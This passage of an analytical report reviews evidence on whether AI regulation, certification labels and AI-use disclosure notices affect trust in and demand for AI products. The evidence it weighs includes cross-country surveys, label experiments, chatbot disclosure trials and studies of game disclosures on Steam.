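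People can reasonably use an AI tool that they think is likely to make mistakes if its price and the expected loss from those mistakes are low. Seventy per cent of employees who use AI at work use free tools, and a bad draft of an email does little harm. People also judge usefulness separately from safety, as 65% believed that AI systems were technically capable, but only 52% believed that they were safe and ethical. A safety rule has more room to raise demand where mistakes can do serious harm, as in tax or medicine, than for free chatbots doing minor tasks.

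### Why trust differs between countries

Answers vary widely between countries. The first three columns of figures in the table come from Gillespie and colleagues. The last comes from an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, as reported by Stanford HAI.

| Country | Willing to trust AI | Use AI at least every few months | Think existing AI rules are adequate | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly |
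|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 76% | 92% | 73% | 65% |
| Hungary | 54% | 50% | 45% | 33% |
| Singapore | 50% | 73% | 52% | 81% |
| United States | 41% | 53% | 29% | 31% |
| Germany | 32% | 51% | 33% | 49% |
| Japan | 28% | 50% | 23% | 32% |

The strictness of AI law explains little of the difference in trust between countries. India had no general AI law at the time of the survey, and trust was higher there than in Germany, which was subject to the AI Act. But China already had binding rules on generative AI, and 68% of people there were willing to trust AI. Within the EU, where the same Act applies everywhere, trust ranged from 25% in Finland to 54% in Hungary.

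Among people with high incomes, 69% trusted AI and 88% used it, compared with 32% and 47% of those with low incomes. Among people with some AI training, 60% trusted AI and 90% used it, compared with 37% and 49% of those without. People under 35 were 13 percentage points more likely to trust AI than those aged 55 and over, but 40 points more likely to use it, so most of the age gap in use must come from something other than trust, such as work, study or habit.

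These personal differences may also affect comparisons between countries, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated. Stanford HAI gives Nigeria as an example. The differences between countries remain after adjusting for age and education, but adjustment cannot fully correct for the people online surveys miss.

Countries rank very differently in usage records than in surveys. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that Canada's share of Claude use was 2.9 times its share of the working-age population, while India's was only 0.27 times. Yet in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 92% of Indians and 50% of Canadians said they used AI regularly. Anthropic also found that, across countries, 1% higher income per person went with 0.7% higher Claude use. Claude is only one product, and Indians may prefer others. Even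 so, a study of trust and adoption could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it used surveys or Claude's records.

People who trust their government to regulate AI also use or trust AI more in some countries, but not in others. Singaporeans trust their government to regulate AI and use AI a lot, while Americans and Japanese do less of both. But Hungarians trust AI more than Singaporeans do, although only a third trust their government to regulate it. A 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center, also reported by Stanford HAI, found that Germans and Dutch people were among the most likely to trust the EU to regulate AI effectively, and Greeks and Italians among the least likely. Yet about 60% of Greeks and Italians told Gillespie and colleagues that they used AI regularly, compared with 51% of Germans and 43% of Dutch people. Measures of trust in government are also not very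 reliable. In Pew's survey, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, while in the Ipsos survey only 31% trusted it to do so responsibly.

Trust in AI is most closely linked to the belief that protection already exists. Gillespie and colleagues found that believing current rules are adequate had a correlation of 0.67 with trusting AI and 0.45 with using it. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) In their statistical model, confidence in safeguards and institutions was the strongest predictor of trust, well ahead of expected benefits or perceived risks.

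This is the best survey evidence that regulation raises demand, but it has several weaknesses. One question asked whether there were enough safeguards to make the respondent "feel comfortable" with AI, which is close to asking about trust itself. The model combines safeguards with confidence in companies, universities and governments, so it cannot separate the effect of the law. It predicts trust and acceptance of AI rather than use. Cause could also run the other way, if people who use AI without trouble conclude that the rules must be working. High earners, who use AI most, are also the most likely to think existing rules adequate (69%, against 28% of low earners) and the least likely to think regulation is needed. Gillespie and colleagues say that their correlations and models do not establish causes.

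### US states with more AI laws

Because US states have passed different numbers of AI laws, it seems possible to compare people's behaviour across states instead of their opinions. Nonnecke (2025), in *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools*, an analysis for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the number of AI laws in effect in each state with Google searches for three chatbots. The correlation was 0.42 for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Gemini and 0.45 for Claude. Nonnecke concluded that state laws do not hinder public interest in these tools and may help increase it.

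The measured correlation of 0.42 is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 50 states the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.63. But the three results don't independently confirm each other, because they are based on the same states and laws, and people curious about one chatbot probably search for others.

A more serious problem is that some third factor could produce both the laws and the searches. Suppose AI laws have no effect on searches, but states with more graduates and technology workers have more laws and more searches. If this factor has a correlation of 0.65 with the number of laws and 0.65 with searches, and nothing else connects the two, then laws and searches will have a correlation of 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42, the same as the figure for ChatGPT.

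States with a larger share of computer and mathematical workers tend to use Claude more, according to Anthropic. California, one of the states Nonnecke names as active in AI law, is also the centre of the US technology industry. It uses Claude 2.13 times as much as expected from its population, according to Axios' *California is among the top states for AI use* (2025). Technology jobs do not fully explain the differences between states, since Anthropic also found that the states with the highest use are not the ones where coding dominates. Wealth may also contribute, since it is strongly linked with Claude use across countries.

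The link with laws is less certain but plausible. In the 50-state survey, 46% of college graduates said that federal AI regulation would not go far enough, compared with 34% of people with a high school education or less. College graduates also interact with AI more often, so a state with many graduates may have both more AI users and more voters who want AI laws. Legislators may also be responding to AI use that is already widespread.

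Nonnecke acknowledges that digital infrastructure, technology industries and AI in schools could help explain the pattern, but does not adjust for them. One could easily check whether a state's number of laws on unrelated subjects predicts chatbot searches equally well. If it did, the AI laws would probably not be the cause.

It is also unclear how the laws would affect demand, since a law on hiring software or election deepfakes does not make ChatGPT safer for someone who uses it to write a letter. A simple count of laws also gives a narrow law the same weight as a broad one. Searches are an imperfect measure of use because regular users can open the app without searching for it.

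The correlation is evidence against the claim that states with AI laws have unusually little interest in chatbots. It doesn't show that the laws didn't reduce interest, since interest in California might have been higher without them. A better test would track searches before and after a law takes effect and compare them with searches in similar states that passed no such law. A comparison at a single date may partly reflect which states started using AI early, because Anthropic found in January 2026 that states are becoming more alike in how much they use Claude.

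### Laws that people have not heard of

Most people in these surveys could not have been responding to AI laws, because they did not know of any. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of respondents were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Since 43% thought existing protection was adequate, at least a quarter must have thought so without knowing of a law that provided it.

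The AI Act had been in force for several months by then, though its first bans had yet to apply. Only 5% of people in the Czech Republic knew of any rules on AI, as did fewer than 17% in France, Germany and most other rich EU countries. In Germany, the share of people who thought AI regulation adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, even though the EU passed the Act in between. Publicity about AI's risks may have grown faster than awareness of the law.

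Surveys can show that most people want AI rules and that few employees give distrust as their reason for avoiding AI. But they cannot measure how much a rule changes AI use unless they compare people who know about the rule with otherwise similar people who don't. An experiment can set up this comparison by showing a safety label to a randomly chosen group of buyers and not to the rest.

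## Experiments with certification labels on AI products

Researchers who show a safety label to some people and not to others have mostly found that the label makes people more willing to use AI. But the effect is smaller in the better samples, and some experiments have found no effect.

### Labels on an invented hiring tool

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed tests. In two of its three experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that uses MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides whom to invite for an interview. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a certification label and a note explaining what it meant. All participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I will use AI systems like MyJob in the future" on a scale from 1 to 7.

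Among 128 people, the label raised the average intention to use MyJob by 1.10 points. Among another 232, a simple label raised it by 2.21 points, and a fuller one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.46. The third experiment used the fuller label and had 846 participants from an online panel, with quotas to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Some rated MyJob and others a fictional music recommender. The average was 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without it, a difference of 0.64. (The paper's regression gives 0.55, but that is the effect for the music recommender alone. For MyJob it was 0.72.)

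The UK figure deserves the most weight. De Almeida and colleagues recruited for the two smaller experiments through social media and direct messages, and most participants were young and lived in Germany. Some may have known the researchers or guessed what they hoped to find. The result with 232 people also seems too large for a small logo to have produced on its own. The published statistics imply that about 99% of those who saw the simple label were keener on MyJob than the average person who saw no label. The same label on the same product had only half as large an effect among the 128 people, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

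In the UK experiment, when a product had no label, participants read that it "has not received a certification label". The researchers did this so that everyone would know such labels existed, but it means that the 0.64-point difference is between a certified product and one explicitly described as uncertified. Most products on sale carry no statement either way, and a label would probably gain less compared with those.

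MyJob's customers are employers, who decide whether to buy the screening tool. A job applicant who says "I will use" it presumably means something like being willing to apply through it. The MyJob results are therefore evidence about the people a rule protects more than about employers' demand. The music recommender is a better test of consumer demand because the listener chooses it, and there the label added 0.55 points.

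### Whether the label works through trust

De Almeida and colleagues asked participants about cognitive trust, the belief that the system is competent, and affective trust, the belief that it has good intentions and integrity. If a label works by building trust, it should make little difference among people who trust the system equally, and both experiments found this. In the experiment with 128 people, the two kinds of trust accounted for 0.86 of the label's 1.10-point effect, and the remaining 0.24 could easily be chance. In the UK experiment, the label had no remaining effect after accounting for trust.

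This fits the argument that safety rules raise demand by raising trust, but doesn't prove it. The researchers randomly assigned the label but not trust, which they measured in the same questionnaire as intention. Someone who liked the sound of MyJob would have scored it high on both. There is a hint of this in the UK results. The label raised cognitive trust, or belief in the system's competence, by 0.79 points, and affective trust, which includes agreeing that MyJob "cares about my well-being", by 0.94. One would expect a label certifying that experts had checked the system against technical and ethical criteria to affect cognitive trust more. The difference is within the range of chance, but people seem to have taken the label as a sign that the product was good in general.

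The fuller label supports the same conclusion. It raised both kinds of trust by about half a point more than the simple label did, although it only named the principles, without showing how MyJob had performed against them. It raised intention to use by only 0.25 points more.

### Whether labels matter more when the stakes are high

In the model of a single purchase, making a mistake seem less likely matters more when the mistake would do more harm, so a label should have a larger effect on a hiring tool than on a music recommender. De Almeida and colleagues found no clear difference. They estimated that the label's effect was 0.17 points larger for MyJob, the hiring tool, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to +0.56. At the top of that range, the label would be twice as effective for hiring as for music. The experiment therefore shows that labels can work for low-stakes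 products, but it doesn't rule out that they work considerably better for high-stakes ones.

An earlier study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), did find that people were more willing to use AI systems with a label. It surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the census by age and gender. Each person chose one low-stakes use of AI (music, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans), and rated their willingness to use each system from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label for digital services with 35 criteria, and answered questions about it. Finally, they rated the same two systems again, assuming both had earned the label. Willingness to use rose by 8.4 points for the high-stakes system and 4.6 points for the low-stakes one.

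However, the high-stakes systems had more room to improve. Willingness to use them started at 52.9 out of 100, compared with 71.5 for the low-stakes systems. The label closed almost the same share of the gap to 100 for both, 18% for high-stakes systems and 16% for low-stakes ones. For trust, the shares were 18% for high-stakes systems and 20% for low-stakes ones.

Scharowski and colleagues also had no comparison group that gave two ratings without hearing about a label. People who have just answered a series of questions about a label can guess why they are being asked for the same rating again, so some of the increase may be due to politeness. Even so, the increase is modest, as shown in the table, which gives each change in intention or willingness to use as a percentage of the whole scale.

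| Experiment | Participants | Change, as % of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| de Almeida and colleagues, simple label, hiring | 128, via social media | +18 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, simple label, hiring | 232, via social media | +37 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, fuller label, hiring | the same 232 | +41 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, fuller label, hiring or music | 846, UK quotas | +11 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, high-stakes uses | 302, Swiss quotas | +8 |
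| Scharowski and colleagues, low-stakes uses | the same 302 | +5 |

The increases are 5–11% in samples that resemble a national population and 18–41% in convenience samples. The lower range is a more sensible guess for the general public.

Labels appear much more effective when people are asked about them directly. In the Swiss survey, 81% said they would prefer an AI system with a label, and 71% said a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision or recommendation. Yet a label raised the same people's willingness to use the systems by only a few points. This gap is a reason to discount opinion polls in which large majorities say regulation would make them trust AI more.

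### What happens to products without a label

A certification label may raise demand for the product that carries it and lower demand for another that doesn't. In the UK experiment, each participant rated either MyJob and MyUni, which evaluates university applications, or the music recommender and one for television series. Half of the participants saw the label on one of their two systems, and the other half saw no label. Intention to use the second system, which never had a label, averaged 3.32 among participants who saw no label and 3.03 among those who saw one on the other system. The label therefore raised intention to use the labelled system by 0.64 points and lowered intention to use the unlabelled one by 0.29 points.

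By a rough calculation, if these numbers applied to a whole market, labelling would raise average intention only if at least 31% of products had the label. Below that share, the total loss for unlabelled products would exceed the total gain for labelled ones. Average intention is a poor guide to total use, though, because someone who wants one music service can switch to a labelled one, and then the unlabelled supplier's loss doesn't reduce adoption. The loss hurts consumers mainly if the labelled products are more expensive or don't do what they need. An unlabelled product might also lose more when the labelled product is a direct rival than when one is a hiring tool and the other a university admissions tool.

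*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a traffic-light label, with red, yellow and green standing for low, intermediate and high trustworthiness. One hundred German speakers in Germany and Austria each rated 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a label and some without. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green.

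The unlabelled products scored about the same as the yellow ones, so compared with no label, a green light raised people's intention to use a product and a red light lowered it. If a law made such labels compulsory, the effect on total demand would depend on how many products earned each colour. Strict thresholds could easily reduce demand at first, which might be good if people had been overrating the products that got red labels.

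Most people had little interest in these products to begin with, regardless of safety. Average intention to use the unlabelled versions was about 2.6 on a 7-point scale for the fridges and 2.5 for the voice assistants, well below the midpoint.

Participants did not take a missing label as a bad sign, although the full disclosure principle predicts that buyers will do so once good suppliers prove their quality. In Pfeuffer (2025), *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, 102 people rated similar products before they had heard of any label, and their ratings also matched the middle grade of the data-security label they saw afterwards. In the 2026 experiment, participants saw labelled and unlabelled products mixed together and still treated the unlabelled ones as average. Under a voluntary scheme, a supplier that expected a red light could therefore skip the label and have its product treated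 as if it had a yellow one. Pfeuffer concludes that graded labels should be compulsory.

De Almeida and colleagues did find a penalty for unlabelled products, but they explicitly told participants that the product had no certificate, whereas Pfeuffer did not comment on the missing label. People may hold a missing label against a product mainly when someone points it out, which shops and websites rarely do.

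### Who responds to labels

Pfeuffer found that people who already trusted AI in general, and people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly, reacted more strongly to the label, raising their ratings more for green products and lowering them more for red ones. This fits poorly with the simple model of demand, in which the buyers a safety rule can win are the worried ones.

People with little trust in AI may have reacted less to the red label only because they already gave unlabelled products low ratings, which left less room for a drop. That can't explain their weaker reaction to the green label, since they had more room to raise their ratings. If the pattern holds in larger samples, labels would affect demand most among people who are already fairly comfortable with AI, with green raising it and red lowering it. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 100 people, half of them with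 university degrees, so the finding is tentative but worth following up.

A certification label may not cover what some people worry about. In Scharowski and colleagues' survey, only 55% agreed that the Digital Trust Label addressed their concerns about AI. The 12 people interviewed in depth talked mostly about what happens to their data, which the label covers. But several wanted to know how often the system was right, which it doesn't cover, and some feared that a label without accuracy figures could lead to blind trust. Eleven of the 12 indicated that the label's "security" criterion meant what they had expected. Only two indicated the same for "fair user interaction", which is a drawback for hiring software, where applicants most need someone to check fairness.

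### Experiments in which labels did little

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals that verify the system, although they understood that kind least. According to OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?*, a summary written for businesses, a study with 436 participants also found that an AI seal had no effect on trust, while explanations of how the system worked improved understanding.

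The label tested by Wischnewski and colleagues did not raise trust, while the one tested by de Almeida and colleagues raised it in all three experiments. Both teams measured trust, so the choice of outcome does not explain the difference.

Part of the difference may come from how many versions each person saw. Someone who rates the same product with and without a label, or 16 products that differ mainly in their labels, will notice the label and may feel expected to react to it. This applies to the experiments by Pfeuffer and by Scharowski and colleagues, but not to de Almeida's two smaller experiments, which showed each person only one version of MyJob and produced the largest effects.

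A better-supported explanation is that a label works only if people trust its issuer. Wischnewski's results directly support this, although people who are trusting in general may simply trust both institutions and AI. The explanation also has to account for the UK experiment, in which the issuer was an unnamed foundation that participants couldn't have known. They did read that the foundation specialised in assessing AI, that a panel of experts had done the checking and that the criteria came from an expert group set up by the European Commission. This description may have reassured them as a familiar name would have, but few buyers would read it on a real product.

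People may also rely on a label only when they know little else about a product. Participants who judged MyJob had only a short description, with no brand, price, reviews or experience of using it. A label can also hurt a product once people find it unreliable. OwnYourAI summarises research in which certification set high expectations, so people lost more trust in an unreliable system if it was certified.

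For a navigation app, this means that a label may persuade people to try the app but do little to keep them using it. For a trust good, such as an employer's screening tool, the label's effect could last for years, whether or not the product deserves it. If the tool is biased, the employer may never see the bias and so have no reason to revise the trust that the label created. Pfeuffer paired labels with products at random and never told participants what a product had to do to earn a green light, but they still trusted the products with green lights more. A label with lax standards might therefore raise demand as much as a strict one until a scandal exposed it.

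### Who should issue the label

*How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports two conjoint experiments with 203 people in Germany. In a conjoint experiment, participants judge many versions of a product or label that differ in several features at once, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the judgement. The choice of certifying organisation had the largest effect on how trustworthy the AI seemed. The certifier's criteria and how often it repeated its checks had moderate effects, while self-certification and codes of conduct had negligible ones.

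What the certificate covered also mattered. For high-risk uses, participants trusted a certificate for the application itself more than one for its development process or for the company's overall management of AI. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the company's management system worked best. This suggests that a company-wide certificate may be enough to reassure buyers of a music service, but not people whose job applications a program will rank.

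Blösser and Weihrauch's *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (2024) compared four possible certifiers. In a sample of 404 people matched to the UK population, each person said how much they approved of one certifier for eight uses of AI, from medical imaging to car insurance. Everyone read that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards.

| Certifier | Average approval (1–7) |
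|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

Participants clearly preferred government certification to commercial certification and self-declaration, but the government's lead over non-governmental organisations could be due to chance. The preference for government certification appeared in health and safety, such as medical imaging and predictive policing, but not in finance or in the allocation of pensions and social housing. Blösser and Weihrauch chose the UK partly because trust in government is low there by European standards, so the preference for public certifiers could be stronger elsewhere.

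Surprisingly, a paid outside auditor did no better than the company vouching for itself. Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that participants did not fully understand the difference. Or people may distrust an auditor who makes money from certification. The Swiss interviewees said, unprompted, that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they assess. This distrust might also explain why, in the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, assurance by an independent third party persuaded fewer people than any other safeguard. "Third party" could mean a ministry or a consulting firm, and people don't seem to regard the two as equivalent.

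These differences are small. The highest- and lowest-rated certifiers are 0.62 points apart on a 7-point scale, and even self-declaration scored slightly above the midpoint. Respondents were also rating their approval of the certifier, and someone can approve of government certification without wanting the product.

The findings are discouraging for the EU's approach to hiring software, because suppliers will assess their own tools, and Kahdan and colleagues found that self-certification had almost no effect. The AI Act's version is stronger than a voluntary promise, since a false declaration can lead to fines and public authorities can inspect the evidence. No one appears to have tested whether people respond differently to a self-assessment when they know that a regulator can punish a false one. If they do, the EU could gain some of the trust that people give to government certifiers without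 paying for a government check of every product, provided that buyers know about the enforcement.

### From intentions to purchases

Sales are hard to estimate from these ratings. In the UK, the label raised average intention from 3.40 to 4.04. Assuming answers followed a bell curve, the label would raise the share of users from about 34% to 51% if everyone who scored at least 4, the midpoint, used the product, and from about 13% to 27% if only those who scored at least 5 did. If no one used it, the label would have no effect on adoption. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases, because MyJob and the music recommender do not exist.

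It also didn't list prices for the products, so it can't show whether a label is worth more to buyers than certification would add to the price. Pfeuffer showed participants two grades of the label side by side and asked what percentage more they would pay for the product with the better grade. The premium was smaller between red and yellow than between yellow and green or between red and green. But participants didn't have to pay anything, and the question implied that the better grade was worth something extra. They also had no base price, so they may not have pictured that a 20% premium on a smart fridge might be several hundred euros.

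The earlier Pfeuffer experiment gives another reason for caution. It compared the traffic light with a text label that conveyed the same information about data security. People trusted products more with the text label, but said they would pay more for products with the traffic light. This suggests that willingness to pay depends on more than trust.

A good label is also worth less to a supplier if it doesn't help the brand. In Pfeuffer's 2026 experiment, the colour of the label's light had no effect on how people later rated the brand's logo. Each logo had appeared with a label only once, so a longer campaign might have an effect. But if a certificate helps only the product it covers, a company with 20 products has to pay for 20 certificates to benefit all of them, and companies will certify fewer products under a voluntary scheme.

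*Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment that measured people's choices in a simulated market instead of their intentions. Participants decided whether to rely on AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were low quality and how much information about them had to be disclosed, then compared participants' choices with those of a perfectly rational decision-maker. Hidden differences in quality reduced adoption, much as Akerlof's theory of used cars predicts. Disclosing even part of the information could improve people's decisions overall.

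That experiment is closer to revealed preference than a rating of MyJob is, and closer to regulation because the market's rules required the disclosure, but it still took place in a laboratory market. In a convincing test, researchers would put a real certificate on some randomly chosen listings of an AI product already on sale, at its normal price, and count purchases and cancellations for a year. An app store or a software marketplace could run this test cheaply. For hiring tools, researchers would have to recruit employers, whom none of the label experiments has studied.

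## Experiments with notices that a product uses AI

Unlike a certification label, an AI notice does not assure buyers that a product is safe. It may alarm them, for example if a bank's customers had assumed that a person was answering their questions. It may also make the product worth less to people who value human work. Kim, Shin and Shin (2026) found in *Enhancing the authenticity of AI-designed souvenirs* that tourists were sceptical of souvenirs designed by AI, but less so when they also saw a sign of verification.

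The EU's notice requirements began to apply in August 2026. Most of the studies below took place earlier or elsewhere, and several test notices that the EU does not require.

### Chatbots that identify themselves

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known result. More than 6,200 customers of a financial services company were randomly assigned to receive a sales call about renewing a loan from either a human worker or a chatbot with a tightly structured script. Chatbots that did not identify themselves as chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%, so it sold slightly less than an inexperienced worker.

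Customers hanging up did not explain the drop. Those who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it was the same chatbot. Disclosure had a weaker effect on customers with experience of AI. The effect was also weaker when the chatbot identified itself late in the call, but EU companies must tell people from the start.

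The 80% figure is now mainly of historical interest. In 2019 few people had spoken to a capable chatbot, whereas two-thirds of respondents to Gillespie and colleagues' 47-country survey use AI regularly. Later studies have found much smaller effects or none, although they also differ in other ways.

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied 11,000 truck drivers who received calls from a Chinese freight platform's voice chatbot. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot identified itself at the start. They were 5.6% more likely to respond when it used filler words and interjections, and results improved even when it also identified itself. The journal's reference number dates the manuscript to 2022, so better technology probably doesn't explain why the effect of disclosure was so much smaller than in 2019. Drivers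 have a stronger reason to listen to an offer of work than customers have to listen to a sales pitch, which may explain the difference.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, tested a current AI sales agent on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. The agent introduced itself by saying "I'm an AI shopping assistant". Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with the agent than without one. On 20 sites with human chat staff, 11.26% of visitors who talked to the agent bought something or took a similar step, such as booking a consultation, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to a person. If the notice still cut sales by 80%, the agent would have to be five times as persuasive as the human staff to match them, which is hard to believe.

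Tannenbaum's company makes the agent, so it had an interest in the result. Visitors who dislike chatbots may also never have opened the chat. That would make the agent look better compared with human staff, but it wouldn't inflate the revenue figure, which counts all visitors. The agent always said it was an AI, so the trial can't show whether it would have sold more without saying so.

Job applicants also seem willing to talk to AI. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Nearly four in five of those given a choice knowingly picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Convenience may have been the main reason, and it evidently outweighed any dislike of AI. This is one of the few hiring results based on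 real choices rather than ratings of an imaginary product.

### Trust in people who admit using AI

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that people place less trust in someone who discloses using AI. Trust fell by 16% for grading, 18% for advertisements and 20% for graphic design, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Neither changing the wording nor making the disclosure mandatory prevented the loss. It was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear.

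A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), traced the loss of trust to three beliefs about the person who used AI: that they were working in an unusual way, were less committed to the job, and were producing less authentic work. These beliefs make sense when clients are paying for a designer's own effort. They apply less well to a tax app, because customers don't expect its maker to fill in each return by hand. The experiments are therefore better evidence about professionals who use AI than about demand for AI products.

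Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes a series of experiments in which Cicek, Gursoy and Lu surveyed more than 1,000 US adults. Products were consistently less popular when their descriptions mentioned AI. The mention reduced people's emotional trust in the product, and Cicek warned against emphasising AI for high-risk products in particular. However, the experiments measured stated intentions rather than actual purchases. They also tested marketing language, which companies can drop, as Cicek advised them to.

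### Labelled advertisements

Clicks on advertisements are a better measure of behaviour, though clicking doesn't involve spending money. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) describes a study by Lee, Ghose, Todri and Adamopoulos in which ads created entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks per view than ads by human experts. Telling people that AI had been involved cut the click rate by 31.5%, compared with unlabelled human-made ads according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If both figures apply to the same kind of ad, then for every 1,000 clicks on a human-made ad, an AI-made one would get as many as 1,190 without a notice and 685 with one, so the notice itself would cut clicks by as much as 42%.

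People may also react to AI when there is no notice. *AI in disguise* analysed more than 16 billion ad views and found that ads with AI-generated images got more clicks than those with human-made images, but only if the images did not look like AI. A notice probably hurts ads most when people would otherwise take them for human work.

In one study that found no harm, the research company MediaScience showed video ads to 900 Americans, with one of four kinds of AI label or none. None of the labels significantly reduced brand choice, memory or liking of the ad, according to EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers*. But if the five groups were equal, each had only about 180 people, so the study could easily have missed a five-point drop in brand choice. MediaScience also has its own AI video platform, which was a partner in the research, as ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels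 show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports. The results may still be compatible, because participants in a study watch the ad anyway, whereas people on a web page may ignore it.

MediaPost's *IAB AI Labeling Cuts Clickthroughs by a Third* reports that the IAB, an advertising trade body, cites the 31.5% figure to argue for labels only where AI could mislead people. The EU's rule on visible labels is already fairly close to that, since it covers deepfakes and some text rather than all AI-made images. For example, an AI-made background behind a shampoo bottle may well need no visible label.

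### A notice that raised trust and lowered sales

A notice can also reduce sales because people believe the AI. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran a field experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-buying platform between November 2024 and August 2025. Some users saw a summary of a car's reviews, which covered either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths. The summary had an "AI-generated" label, a "human editor-generated" label or no label.

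With the balanced summary, the AI label raised dealer appointments from 1,752 to 2,164 but cut purchases from 70 to 38, in groups of about 22,000 people each. Because purchases are rare, the size of the drop is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 65%. The group shown the human label made 97 purchases, so having a label did not by itself reduce purchases.

Choi and colleagues think that people believed the AI had systematically processed many reviews, which made the whole summary more credible. The strengths persuaded them to visit a dealer, but the weaknesses put them off when they were about to spend some $62,000. The results for the positive-only summary fit this explanation, because the AI label did not reduce purchases when there were no weaknesses to believe. The fall in sales may even have helped shoppers, if the label kept them from buying cars that were expensive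 to run.

The table shows the field results with and without a notice.

| Study | What had the notice | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Sales call about a loan | Purchases −80% |
| Xu and colleagues | Call to a truck driver | Responses −11% |
| Lee and colleagues | Online ad | Clicks −31.5%, compared with an unlabelled human-made ad |
| Choi and colleagues | Balanced summary of car reviews | Appointments +19%, purchases −48% |
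| Choi and colleagues | Positive-only summary | Appointments −8%, purchases about the same |

### Games on Steam

Since January 2024, the online store Steam has required game developers to disclose their use of generative AI. This is a private company's rule, but it covers thousands of products sold at real prices. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) compared reviews of games with the notice to reviews of games tagged "procedural generation", an older technique in which algorithms build levels or worlds. Players recommended the AI games in 68.4% of reviews and the others in 86.3%.

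The notice probably explains only part of that gap. AI games are cheaper and more often free, and among paid games the gap was just 8 percentage points (78.9% against 86.9%). Only 4.7% of reviews of AI games mentioned AI. About half of those reviews recommended the game, so leaving them out would raise AI games' overall recommendation rate by about one point. Some players may have disliked the AI art without mentioning AI, but they would have disliked it without a notice too.

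Other players objected to AI on principle. One reviewer called a game nearly perfect but refused to recommend it because some of its background artwork was AI-made. Such players learn something they care about from the notice, and a better product will not change their minds.

Reviews also leave out everyone who saw the notice and didn't buy. Ross Burton of the firm Game Oracle tried to account for these people by using the number of reviews each game received in its first month as a stand-in for sales. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam can reduce the number of reviews* reports that, among 9,879 paid games from 2025, those with an AI notice had about 53% fewer reviews after adjusting for publisher, developer experience and type of game. AI made no difference among low-quality games.

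Before the adjustment, games without the notice had only slightly more reviews, so the result depends heavily on adjusting for the right factors. Burton calculated that a hidden factor could explain the gap if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and cut reviews by 22%. A small art budget could plausibly have both effects.

There is also evidence that players accept these games. In a sample analysed in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026), the median AI-disclosed game had 85.9% positive reviews. This isn't directly comparable with Bazzaz and Cooper's 68.4%, because a median counts every game equally, while their figure gives the most weight to the games with the most reviews. In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews for words associated with criticism of AI. These words appeared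 at a rate of 22% for games with the notice and 17% for games without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The list included words such as "lazy", which players also use about human work.

None of these studies can separate the effect of the notice from the effect of the AI content itself. Researchers could do so by tracking sales of games that added the notice after launch but did not otherwise change.

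### News, images and social media posts

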